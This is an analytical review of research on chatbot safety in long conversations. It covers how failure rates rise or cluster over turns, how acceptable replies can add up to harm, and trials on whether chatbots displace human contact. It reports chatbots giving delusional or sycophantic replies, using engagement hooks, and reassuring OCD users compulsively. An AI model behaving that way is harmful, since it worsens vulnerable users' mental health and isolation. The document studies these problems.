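They also suggest that newer models degrade less, though the developer seems to matter more than the release date. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out within a week of each other in November 2025. OpenAI's newer model held steadier in the company's 40-turn test. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated its experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, a modest improvement from 39%, and some models lost only 10% to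 20% on Python tasks.

Moore and colleagues found a bigger change in the rate of delusional replies in short stretches of conversation, from about 50% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The rate has not fallen steadily, though, since the older GPT-4 Turbo was at 32.3%. GPT-5.4 still gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often as the researchers added earlier messages, so a low rate in a short stretch doesn't mean the rate stays low. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.1.

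### Equal averages, different paths

A model that weakens over a conversation and one that improves can have the same average score. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a case of this in an audit of ChatGPT. They took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, on subjects such as conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had a language model play the user from there on. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants pasted in every message by hand, and through the API, which lets software send messages to a model directly. This produced 56 conversations of 20 replies each, and two assistants graded every reply.

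On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly early in the conversation, with a peak at the fourth reply, while GPT-5 rarely did so at first and did so most often near the end. GPT-5's pattern is clearly better for a user whose beliefs become more extreme as the chat goes on, but an average over the whole conversation doesn't show this difference.

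The audit also raises a problem for testing through the API, which is how nearly everyone tests. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. In August, the API version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but by October the ratio had reversed. A measurement of how fast a model degrades may therefore be wrong for the website and out of date within two months. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, and there were only 14 conversations per condition, but these gaps are too big for those limitations alone to explain.

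### What a 1% failure rate adds up to

If 1% of a chatbot's replies are bad and failures are independent, about 63% of 100-reply conversations ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) would contain at least one bad reply. The calculation is the same as for OpenAI's 95% figure.

If earlier replies act as precedent, failures shouldn't be treated as independent. For example, a model might fail 0.1% of the time until its first failure in a conversation and 20% of the time afterwards. Over 100 replies, its average failure rate would be about 1%, but the chance that a conversation contains any failure would be $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or just under 10%. Those conversations would contain an average of about eleven bad replies each.

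Two models could get the same score on a test that draws replies at random from 100-reply conversations, even if one gives most users one or two bad replies while the other gives nine in ten users none and repeatedly fails the rest. The second model is probably more dangerous, since a person in crisis may recover more easily from one bad answer among ninety-nine good ones than from repeated bad answers.

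Failures also cluster because some conversations are riskier from the start. If the failure rate $p$ differs between conversations, with an average of $\bar{p}$, then over $n$ replies

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^n\right] \le 1 - (1-\bar{p})^n$$

The 63% figure, which assumes one uniform failure rate, is therefore a ceiling on the share of affected conversations. Actual rates may differ widely between conversations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations with an increasingly distressed user, some with delusional beliefs and some without. Every model's failure rate stayed below 6% without the delusions, but with them the models split into two groups, and which model the user was talking to became the strongest predictor of failure. Users with delusional beliefs who talk to a weak model may experience a very large share of all the failures.

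In the invented model, the failure rate rises smoothly from 0.1% at the first reply to about 2% at the hundredth, which can be mistaken for gradual decay on a chart. Yet nine in ten conversations are exactly as safe at the end as at the beginning. The average rises because a growing share of conversations has tipped over. Either process could produce Salmani and Lewis's figures or OpenAI's chart. If conversations tip, catching the first bad reply and restarting the thread would prevent most of the harm, whereas gradual decay would call for stronger safeguards throughout. Laban's team recommends restarting with a summary of the user's requests when a task goes wrong, but for a person in distress the summary would also have to include the warning signs.

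### Testing the right replies

If a tester used the same rubric to grade 1,000 first replies and 1,000 hundredth replies from the invented model, about one of the first replies and about twenty of the hundredth replies would fail.

Degradation is therefore best understood as a sampling problem. The safety experiments that found it largely graded one reply at a time. Llama Guard marked each reply in Salmani and Lewis's conversations separately, the coders scored each answer to Lee separately, and Moore and colleagues' grader judged single replies with the preceding messages in view. Reply-level grades can detect this kind of harm when the replies come from late in long conversations, but not when the test stops at the first message.

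Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages, partly because longer threads were much more expensive to run and partly because they couldn't reliably remove personal details from them.

Sampling only the last replies would also be a mistake. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations of ten exchanges and scored every reply. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for recognising a crisis, but in a scenario where a minor disclosed self-harm, it scored 3.6 in the early replies. The newer GPT-5-mini never went below 7.8 in that scenario, though it gave unsafe advice somewhat more often. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own company's product, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Still, a tester who looked only at the tenth reply could have missed GPT-4o's lapse, so scores should be reported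 with the position of the reply.

Replay results also depend on who wrote the earlier part of the thread. Most replay tests use a history written by a different model, and Moore and colleagues warn that this may put the tested model in a situation it would never have reached by itself. When they ran GPT-4o on threads that had mostly come from GPT-4o, it gave delusional replies 50% of the time, compared with 86% in the originals. Some of that gap was inevitable because they had picked the originals for being harmful. Some may come from features of the live product that the replay left out, such as memory of earlier conversations. Late replies from a replay test are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often real users get bad answers.

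Developers could make that estimate from their own logs by sampling replies at, say, the 1st, 10th, 50th and 200th position in real conversations, grading them with their existing rubrics, and publishing the failure rate for each position. They would also have to separate the effect of conversation length from differences between users, since people who reach a 200th reply differ from people who stop at the tenth. Replaying the same users' opening messages to the same model would help.

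## Whether acceptable replies can add up to a harmful pattern

Grading late replies can catch degradation, but it may miss accumulation, in which each reply is acceptable by itself. The argument that even perfect reply-level grades can miss such harm has four steps:

1. Some harms depend on how often something happens, whether a person has any other source of it, or how it is spread over time.
2. A reply-level grade compares one reply with a rule for that reply.
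3. Every reply in a harmful series can satisfy the rule.
4. Therefore a chatbot can get perfect reply-level grades and still contribute to harm.

The fourth step follows from the others, but it shows only that perfect grades and harm can occur together, which might be very rare.

### Twelve weeks of good replies

Daniel, an invented user, is 41 and recently divorced, and he works from home. He goes to a pub quiz with old friends on Thursdays and phones his sister on Sundays. He starts talking to a chatbot in the evenings, opening a new conversation each time. Over twelve weeks he has 63 conversations and gets 1,200 replies.

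| Weeks | Evenings with the chatbot per week | Replies per evening | Replies per week suggesting he see people | Calls and meetings with people per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 4–6 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| 7–9 | 6 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 10–12 | 7 | 25 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose also that Daniel would have seen people on some of those evenings if he hadn't had the chatbot to talk to.

A grader rates the replies one at a time. In week 2 Daniel dreads the quiz because a friend of his ex-wife will be there, and the chatbot suggests going for an hour. In week 5 he is tired and asks if it would be rude to skip it. The chatbot says that missing one night is fine and that he could message the team. In week 9 he has quarrelled with his sister, and the chatbot sympathises, explains how she might see it and suggests a call at the weekend. In week 11 they discuss a book about the Baltic, and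 the chatbot's facts are correct. No reply criticises his friends or begs him to stay, and every reply is consistent with OpenAI's aim that its models support and respect users' real-world relationships. All 1,200 replies pass, and each of the 63 conversations would also pass if graded separately.

Someone who read the whole history would probably be less happy with it. On eight Thursdays, Daniel asked about skipping the quiz, and each time the chatbot told him that missing one night was fine. The share of replies advising him to see people fell from one in 15 to one in 175, and the chatbot never asked whether he had followed any of that advice.

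Even that reader couldn't be sure that anything was wrong. The information in the table's last column is not in the chats, because Daniel rarely mentions calls he didn't make. If the same 1,200 replies had gone to a man recovering from an operation while his friends were abroad, they might have helped him get through a bad winter. The chat history is a reason to ask Daniel how he is doing, but whether the chatbot harmed him depends on facts about his life.

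### Harms that depend on repetition, exclusivity or timing

The best evidence for the first premise comes from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have unwanted, distressing thoughts and feel driven to relieve the distress through acts such as washing, checking or asking others for reassurance. The relief is temporary, and giving in to the urge tends to make the disorder worse. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain that when relatives keep answering a patient's anxious questions, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. In the standard treatment, patients face what they fear without performing the compulsion, and so learn that the disaster they expect doesn't happen. Reassurance ends the uncertainty before they can learn this.

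Suppose someone asks whether they could catch HIV from a door handle. "No" is accurate and kind, and it does no harm to most people who ask once. If the same frightened person asks forty times, the last "no" is as accurate as the first but may be making an illness worse.

Relatives eventually get tired of giving reassurance or refuse. Zaboski and colleagues argue that a chatbot removes this limit, since a user can ask again, or regenerate the answer, until it fits the doubt. In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) examined 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD, 31 of which described compulsions involving AI. Several people had turned to a chatbot to avoid bothering family or friends. One supposed that their friends now thought they were better because they had stopped asking them questions.

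Barkhuff sorted the posts alone and did not draw them at random, so they can't show how common this is. Zaboski and colleagues point out that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with treatment as reassurance from relatives does. Even without such a study, the evidence from families establishes that some harms come from repetition.

Clinicians who audit chatbots make a similar distinction. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model scores whole conversations on 39 scales. Some cover fairly clear-cut failures, such as enabling self-harm, while others cover behaviour that matters clinically only in some contexts, at some intensities or when it recurs.

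Exclusivity is different because the wording of a reply doesn't show how many other people the user has talked to that week. The chatbot's sympathy in week 12 is no worse than in week 1, but by then Daniel gets little sympathy from anyone else.

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who gives ten signs of mental distress. In one conversation, the signs may reflect curiosity about the subject, but spread over ten weekly sessions, they may indicate a more serious problem. The amount of text is about the same, so a model that estimates elapsed time from the length of the thread would miss the difference. Their example concerns recognising risk in a user rather than causing harm, but it does mean that the right reply can depend on the period over which the signs appear.

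### Sorting harms by timescale

Three papers from 2026 classify harms partly by how long they take to develop. One of them, *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three timescales. Single-turn harm comes from a wrong output, such as a bad answer in a crisis, and existing safety tests mostly cover it. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure, and evaluators may not be able to flag any single output as wrong. Long-term harm changes what people expect from others and how they judge their own emotions, without their noticing.

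Ifländer and colleagues consider multi-turn and long-term harms different in kind, but their summary table puts both in the same column, and they don't say where one ends and the other begins. Their multi-turn examples include both flattery that reinforces harmful behaviour, which a grader can often spot in one reply, and over-dependence, which may not be visible in any single reply.

Mitchell and colleagues instead sort long-term effects by what changes in the person. They list socio-affective effects such as loneliness, cognitive ones such as lost skills, epistemic ones such as altered beliefs, and clinical ones such as worsening mental illness. They include any effect that grows or first appears with continued use. A short study might catch an effect that starts small and grows, but it would miss one that appears only after months.

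Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, come closest to arguing that acceptable replies can add up to a harmful pattern. They define accumulative risk as risk that develops through the repetition, order, persistence or feedback of interactions. Their "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" is that assessors underestimate such harms when they concentrate on catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. They argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a chatbot's outputs does not show that it is safe for sustained use.

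They also make clear that repetition is not harmful in itself, since it helps people learn and can provide useful support. In their view, an assessment has to specify a bad outcome and then investigate whether chatbot use contributes to it. Without that step, assessors could not distinguish a daily language lesson from a daily compulsion.

All three papers are mainly conceptual. They make a good case that long-term harms deserve separate study, but none documents a person harmed by a series of chatbot replies that had all passed a careful grader.

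### Rules for a single reply

The second premise is nearly true by definition, but real tests make its consequences clearer. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour, first published in May 2026 and later extended. After two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, Huang and colleagues drew up a code of conduct that bars chatbots from posing as human, flattering users, presenting themselves as a substitute for people or using hooks to keep a conversation going. They tested only the requirements that a judge can assess from a single reply, leaving out others such as supporting users who want to limit their time and avoiding excessive notifications.

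One of their rules covers users who express loneliness or conflict with friends and family. A reply breaks it if, among other things, the assistant "consistently" sides with the user. A judge that sees only one reply can tell whether the assistant sided with the user in that reply, but not whether it does so consistently.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, the researchers withheld the conversation from their automated grader so that earlier turns wouldn't influence its view of each reply. Because the grader was still supposed to penalise a chatbot for missing clear escalation, they gave it a written description of the user's situation and where it was heading. That works for a scripted case, but nobody writes such a description for a real user.

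*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a safety filter for companion chatbots that learns from unsafe conversations. For each one, the researchers find the first offending reply,

$$t^* = \min \mathcal{E}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of replies that a judge cited as evidence. They train the filter to accept the conversation up to the reply before $t^*$ and reject it once $t^*$ is included, and they discard everything later. This is a sensible way to teach a filter when to step in, but it assumes that there is an offending reply. In Daniel's case $\mathcal{E}$ is empty and has no minimum. If the judge had to cite something anyway, it might pick the fifth "missing one night is fine", and the filter would learn that a harmless sentence is dangerous.

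### Whether every reply in a harmful series can pass

Philosophers have studied the structure of the third premise for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000 and are so close together that he can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. Taking the money makes sense every time, since the next setting feels no worse. But if he always takes it, he ends up in excruciating pain that he would not have accepted for any amount of money.

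White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, thinks people often repeat an act whose bad effects are slight each time but significant in total. Staying in with the chatbot for one more evening does Daniel almost no harm, but sixty-three such evenings may lose him his place on the quiz team.

Daniel's situation is harder to foresee than the self-torturer's but easier to escape. The self-torturer can try every setting each week, so he knows where he is heading, whereas Daniel can't see week 12 in advance. But Daniel can turn back at any time by phoning a friend, as long as his friends are still willing to talk.

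The puzzle proves that a series can go badly even when no step is objectionable, but not that chatbots produce such series. The record of harm so far points mostly to individually bad replies. Ifländer and colleagues cite the study of logs from users who reported psychological harm, in which the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. A strict grader could have failed a large share of those messages individually.

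Ifländer and colleagues also cite the case of a teenager whom a recommendation system had shown more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content, and argue that no single recommendation harmed her. A better-documented case is that of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died in 2017. The Independent reported that the coroner at her inquest criticised algorithms that had produced "binge periods" of material, some of which she hadn't requested. He concluded that what she saw had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. An executive at Meta, which owns Instagram, said she believed the disputed posts were safe when Molly viewed them. The coroner was judging the whole series of posts, while the executive was judging the posts individually, which fits the third premise. But Molly's family argued that some posts had encouraged suicide, so the case doesn't clearly show acceptable items adding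 up to harm.

The third premise is therefore true as a claim about what can happen. Real harmful histories probably tend to mix a few replies that a good grader would fail with many more that it would pass. Grading each reply would then reveal some of the problem but underestimate its size.

### Giving the grader the whole history

One objection is that a grader could read all of Daniel's chats and then fail the eighth reply that says "missing one night is fine". Grading single replies would then be enough, provided the grader has the history.

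As far as information goes, this is correct. Let $F$ be any rule for a whole history that returns 1 for acceptable and 0 for harmful. Define the grade of the latest reply $r_n$, given everything before it, $h_n$, as

$$g(h_n, r_n) = F(h_n, r_n)$$

The reply-level grade now detects everything that the history-level grade detects. The two differ only in what the rule refers to, and someone still has to write $F$.

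The chatbot's answer is clearly fine the first time Daniel asks and seems wrong by the eighth, but it is hard to say why it should change at the fourth or the sixth. The rule would also have to specify whether eight times in twelve weeks is different from eight times in a year, and whether being ill counts the same as being tired. A developer could choose numbers, but to choose them well it would need to know what happened to people like Daniel after the fourth and eighth times.

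Access to the history isn't enough by itself. Huang and colleagues also tested models on later turns of real conversations. Their judge could read everything up to the reply it was grading, but they told it to evaluate only that reply and use the earlier turns as context. Apart from the word "consistently", nothing in the rules for social behaviour concerns how often something has happened, so Daniel's eighth answer would most likely pass that test too. He also asked his earlier questions in other conversations, so a developer would first have to supply them to the grader, as OpenAI has begun to do with some earlier context.

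Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could decline questions that a user keeps repeating, or pause interactions that have lasted for hours. A grader could apply these rules about patterns to a single reply, but they would also affect people with good reasons to repeat themselves. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), one person's record of three years of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, describes answers that reassured the author but left them wanting to check again. The paper warns evaluators to distinguish this urge from the monitoring that a care plan requires. It also distinguishes a chatbot's suggestion to stop checking from evidence that the person did stop, which may only appear in later episodes.

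Another problem with penalising the reply at which the count runs out is that a model might learn to turn Daniel away on the eighth Thursday, when it would have been more useful to ask him on the third whether he still wanted to go to the quiz.

### Raising the standard for each reply

Another objection is that acceptable replies can add up to harm only if the standard for accepting them is too low.

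Suppose each reply adds some small amount of harm $d_i$ and passes if $d_i \le \varepsilon$. After $n$ replies the total can be as high as $n\varepsilon$. To guarantee that 1,200 passing replies never add up to a serious harm of size $T$, the grader must insist on

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T}{1200}$$

This would require a grader to detect less than a tenth of one percent of a serious harm in a single friendly message, which no grader can do. The sum is also too simple, since the fortieth reassurance may do more damage than the first thirty-nine. A standard that allowed for this would have to refer to the earlier replies, so it would have the same difficulty as the rule $F$.

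A developer could try a cruder standard, such as requiring every reply to encourage human contact. Daniel would then have received 1,200 reminders to see his friends, some during a discussion of the Baltic. He would have learned to skip them or switched to another chatbot. The same rule would also add social advice to ordinary chats about recipes and taxes.

The nine rules in *EUDAIMONIA* are a more reasonable attempt, and they are already strict. A chatbot breaks the rule on engagement hooks if it invites the user to get in touch anytime or adds an affectionate sign-off to a neutral answer. Grok 4.7, the best of 26 models, broke at least one rule on 32% of the opening messages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 41%. Graders also disagree about what such rules mean. GPT-5.4 flagged 79% of the replies for engagement hooks, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49% of the same replies. Daniel's chatbot was only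 pleasant, well-informed company every evening, and a chatbot could be that without ever breaking any of the nine rules.

Stricter standards also have drawbacks. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that overly cautious answers to health questions are dangerous for people with anxiety or OCD. It cites research in which 30% to 50% of people looking up health questions online already had health anxiety. A warning that is sensible for most users could set off another round of checking in these people. Li, Jiang and Liu likewise advise against a chatbot that turns confrontational whenever a conversation gets repetitive.

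Better standards would still help, because they would remove the bad replies from conversation histories that contain both good and bad ones. But no standard that is workable in ordinary chats would rule out acceptable replies adding up to a harmful pattern.

### Whether early replies predict later ones

A more practical objection is that developers don't need to detect every harmful pattern directly. If a chatbot's first replies predict how it will behave later, a short test may be good enough.

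Huang and colleagues found some support for this. They took 90 opening messages from their benchmark and the replies from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which made 270 conversations. A small language model, told nothing about the rules, played the user for three more exchanges. Each model continued its own conversations, except that a newer Gemini replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer available. A judge from a different company then checked each new reply against the rules that the opening message tended to trigger.

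When the first reply had broken a rule, the model broke the same rule again in 82.4% of cases. When the first reply had been clean, the model broke the rule within three exchanges in 45.9% of cases. The first figure is 1.79 times the second, and the ratio stayed between 1.73 and 1.92 when Huang and colleagues used any one of three judges throughout. The first reply therefore helps predict later violations, but many conversations that started clean still went wrong, which is why Huang and colleagues describe their opening scores as lower bounds on what users encounter.

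Part of the link may come from the opening message rather than the model. Someone who begins by asking for admiration probably invites flattery at every turn. Violations do appear to cluster in some conversations. When the first reply was clean, the violation rate rose from 25.6% in the second reply to 31.5% in the fourth. If those violations had been independent, more than 60% of these conversations would have included at least one, but only 45.9% did.

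Huang and colleagues also compared 15 models on opening messages and on 229 real conversations of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply had been clean but a later one had not. The two rankings were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical order), but some models ranked very differently. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because both used flattery and artificially casual speech much more often in the later turns. Testing only opening messages would have overrated both models.

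For Daniel, the more serious limitation is that the study uses violations in first replies to predict later violations. His chatbot never broke a rule, so there was no later violation to predict. Chatbots that avoid hooks and flattery may well also be less likely to displace friends, since hooks and flattery make people want to come back, but testing this would require following users over time.

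Huang and colleagues also describe the behaviours they measure as precursors of harm and don't claim that a single bad reply hurts anyone. They present their simulated conversations as a check on their opening-turn scores, not as evidence of long-term effects on real people. They acknowledge that their test on real conversations is limited, as replay tests usually are, because the model's replies don't affect the rest of the conversation. They conclude that the next step is to study real users over time.

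### The user's own choices

The last objection is that the harm, if there is any, comes from Daniel's decisions. The chatbot never lied to him or told him to stay in, and it advised him to go out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes the aim of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. A chatbot that decided Daniel was spending his evenings badly would be overstepping, and many adults would resent it.

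Li, Jiang and Liu reply that choices and influences are hard to separate. They draw on research into media selection, which describes how people pick a programme because of their existing interests, the programme changes those interests, and the changed interests affect the next choice. In the same way, Daniel's question on the eighth Thursday may partly reflect seven earlier answers that made staying in feel normal, so his repeated choice is weak evidence that he wanted this all along. Li, Jiang and Liu consider responsibility shared between users, who make the choices, and platforms, which influence the options and the feedback. They also accept that the influence may run the other way, with people using the chatbot because they have become more isolated.

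If people with Daniel's pattern of use tend to lose touch with their friends, a developer would want to know, regardless of who is to blame. A perfect set of grades for individual replies would not reveal this tendency.

The objection is strongest against the claim that falling human contact is harmful by definition. Some people are happier with fewer visitors, and a man who thought it over in week 12 and preferred his new evenings could reasonably deny that he had been harmed. So the standard for harm should probably come, as far as possible, from the person's own aims. Many of the posters in Barkhuff's study would count as harmed by their own account, because they were asking how to stop using AI for reassurance, even though they had chosen to ask each question. The self-torturer would also count as harmed, since he never wanted to end up in agony.

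This suggests a way for a chatbot to help without overruling anyone. In week 1 it could ask Daniel what he wants to keep in his life. If he said the quiz, it could remind him of that the third time he asked about skipping it, then accept whatever he decided. It would need to remember the earlier conversation and have his consent to do so. A grader who saw only that evening's messages could not tell why this reply was better than kindly assuring him again that missing one night is fine.

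## Displacement of human contact and other effects outside the transcript

Daniel's calls and meetings with other people fell from nine a week to two. Whether the chatbot displaced this contact depends on what he would have done without it. If he would have gone to the quiz on some of the Thursdays he stayed in, the chatbot replaced time with his friends. If he would have watched television instead, he may have been better off with the chatbot.

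Let $Y_1$ be the weekly hours a person would spend with other people if they had a chatbot, and $Y_0$ the hours they would spend without one. The chatbot displaces human contact if $Y_1 < Y_0$. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person, but researchers can estimate the average difference by randomly choosing who gets a chatbot or who loses access to one.

Without random assignment, other explanations fit the same facts. A chatbot may *supplement* human contact by filling hours that would have been empty anyway, or by helping a shy person rehearse a phone call that they then make. Someone who had already lost touch with friends may have tried a chatbot because they were lonely. Or something else, like Daniel's divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of companion chatbot users, found that heavier users had smaller social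 networks, but it could not establish whether they had withdrawn from people or were filling a gap that was already there.

Causation can also run both ways. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Feeling emotionally isolated predicted more use of chatbots for company later, and more use predicted feeling more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk described the effects as small and cautioned against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could drive both isolation and chatbot use. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants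 completed all four surveys, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*. Both measures concern how people feel about their relationships, so they don't show whether anyone saw less of their friends.

Displacement would matter less if a chatbot were as good as a person. 404 Media describes a trial from the same laboratory in which 300 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a student they didn't know, chatting with a chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal. The chatbot ran on a small, now dated model, so a current one might do better.

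### Why the chats may show nothing

A chatbot transcript doesn't show the calls a user didn't make. An experiment from November 2026 suggests that this matters even for people who don't use chatbots for company.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day ($\beta = -0.10$, $p = 0.03$). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

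Chatbot use can displace human contact even when the chats contain nothing emotional. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula misses the conversation they might have had by asking a colleague instead. No sensible grader would mark the reply down for this, and tests of emotional reliance would not include the exchange. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

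Participants in the experiment knew that they were abstaining, and those who expected a break from technology to do them good may have reported that it did. Giving up a tool for two weeks is also not the exact reverse of starting to use it, because someone who suddenly has no assistant needs help at once, and the nearest source may be a person. The difference in loneliness between the groups persisted, at $-0.16$, two weeks after participants had gone back to AI. If AI displaced human contact only by taking up time, the benefit should have faded by then, so perhaps participants had revived habits that lasted. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of displacement than any survey, because participants were chosen at random to stop.

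Some users write about cancelled plans, and their chat logs can contain signs of overreliance. For other users, a grader would have to infer how their lives are going from messages about other things. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models which estimate psychological traits from text can serve only as weak approximations unless they are properly validated. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that even a complete chat history leaves out how the user understood the replies, who else advised them and what happened elsewhere in their life.

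### What trials lasting weeks have found

In the best-known trial, a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, researchers randomly assigned 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, non-personal or personal conversations. 404 Media quotes the paper's March 2025 version as finding that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness". The updated version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Heavy use was linked to worse outcomes in every condition, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so some may have used it more because they were already lonely.

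*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the trial measured human contact with a six-question form of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which counts people rather than hours. Respondents report how many relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Daniel's score might not change if he spent less time with the same people but still heard from them once a month. A null result on this scale after four weeks is therefore weak evidence that time with people stayed the same.

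*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used the same scale with 2,028 British adults. The researchers altered the internal activations of an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. A multiplier, $\lambda$, set the strength from $-1$ (cold and formal) to $+1$ (relationship-seeking). Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

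The warmer versions produced more attachment. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the colder versions, and the feeling of being understood was 10 points higher. Intentions to seek AI companionship also rose. But a combined score for loneliness and social connectedness differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval $-0.02$ to $0.10$).

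This null result is weak evidence about displacement. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, and everyone was supposed to talk for the same short time, about half an hour a week. If that time displaced any human contact, it would have done so in both groups, so comparing them would not reveal it. Fixing the conversation time is good practice for isolating the effect of warmth, but in ordinary use a warmer chatbot might displace human contact because users spend longer with it.

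*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that most directly measured time with people. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans were assigned a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal dilemmas, each at least seven turns long. The sycophantic group spent about as much time with others as the neutral group ($d = -0.03$, where $d$ is a difference in standard deviations) but found it less satisfying, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale ($d = 0.20$).

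So an effect outside the transcript need not be displacement of human contact. Participants seem to have been comparing their friends with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, after one conversation with the sycophantic version, people were more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough ($d = 0.26$), and they expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand it.

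Ibrahim and colleagues saw no social withdrawal within three weeks, though chatbot use could still displace human contact if people who have already talked enough about a problem don't phone anyone about it. They chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because uncritical agreement would matter most there. The effects in ordinary chats may be smaller.

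Studies of how companionship develops tend to measure the bond with the chatbot but not contact with people. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 users of Replika and Character.AI to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants saw it more as they saw their own companions. The researchers measured attachment, the intensity of the relationship and dependence, but not time with people, and had no comparison group. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial from Google DeepMind with 992 people, found that seeking relationship advice from AI could influence people's stated willingness to seek it from humans. Willingness is closer to displacement than attachment is, but it is not a measure of actual contact.

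*Living with AI Companions* (2026) recorded time spent with people in person, in repeated surveys of companion users. Among those who kept using their companions, the analysis linked heavier use to less time in person, and less time in person to lower wellbeing. This is consistent with displacement, but the estimated effect along this path was very small ($-0.02$). The survey also recorded time in person and wellbeing at the same point, so unhappiness may have led people to spend less time with others, rather than the reverse.

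### What weeks can show about months

In the invented table, Daniel's contacts stayed at nine a week for the first three weeks. A three-week trial of people like him would have correctly found no displacement.

A short trial can prove that an effect is possible within weeks, as Zhao and colleagues' did, but it can't show what happens later. Extrapolating from the first month is risky even when the trend looks clear. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants at first rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Over the same month, reliance on the chatbot rose among people who discussed emotional subjects, relative to those who discussed politics. Sadness at parting rose too, though mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. These results could support both the expectation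 that the novelty will wear off and the expectation that dependence will grow.

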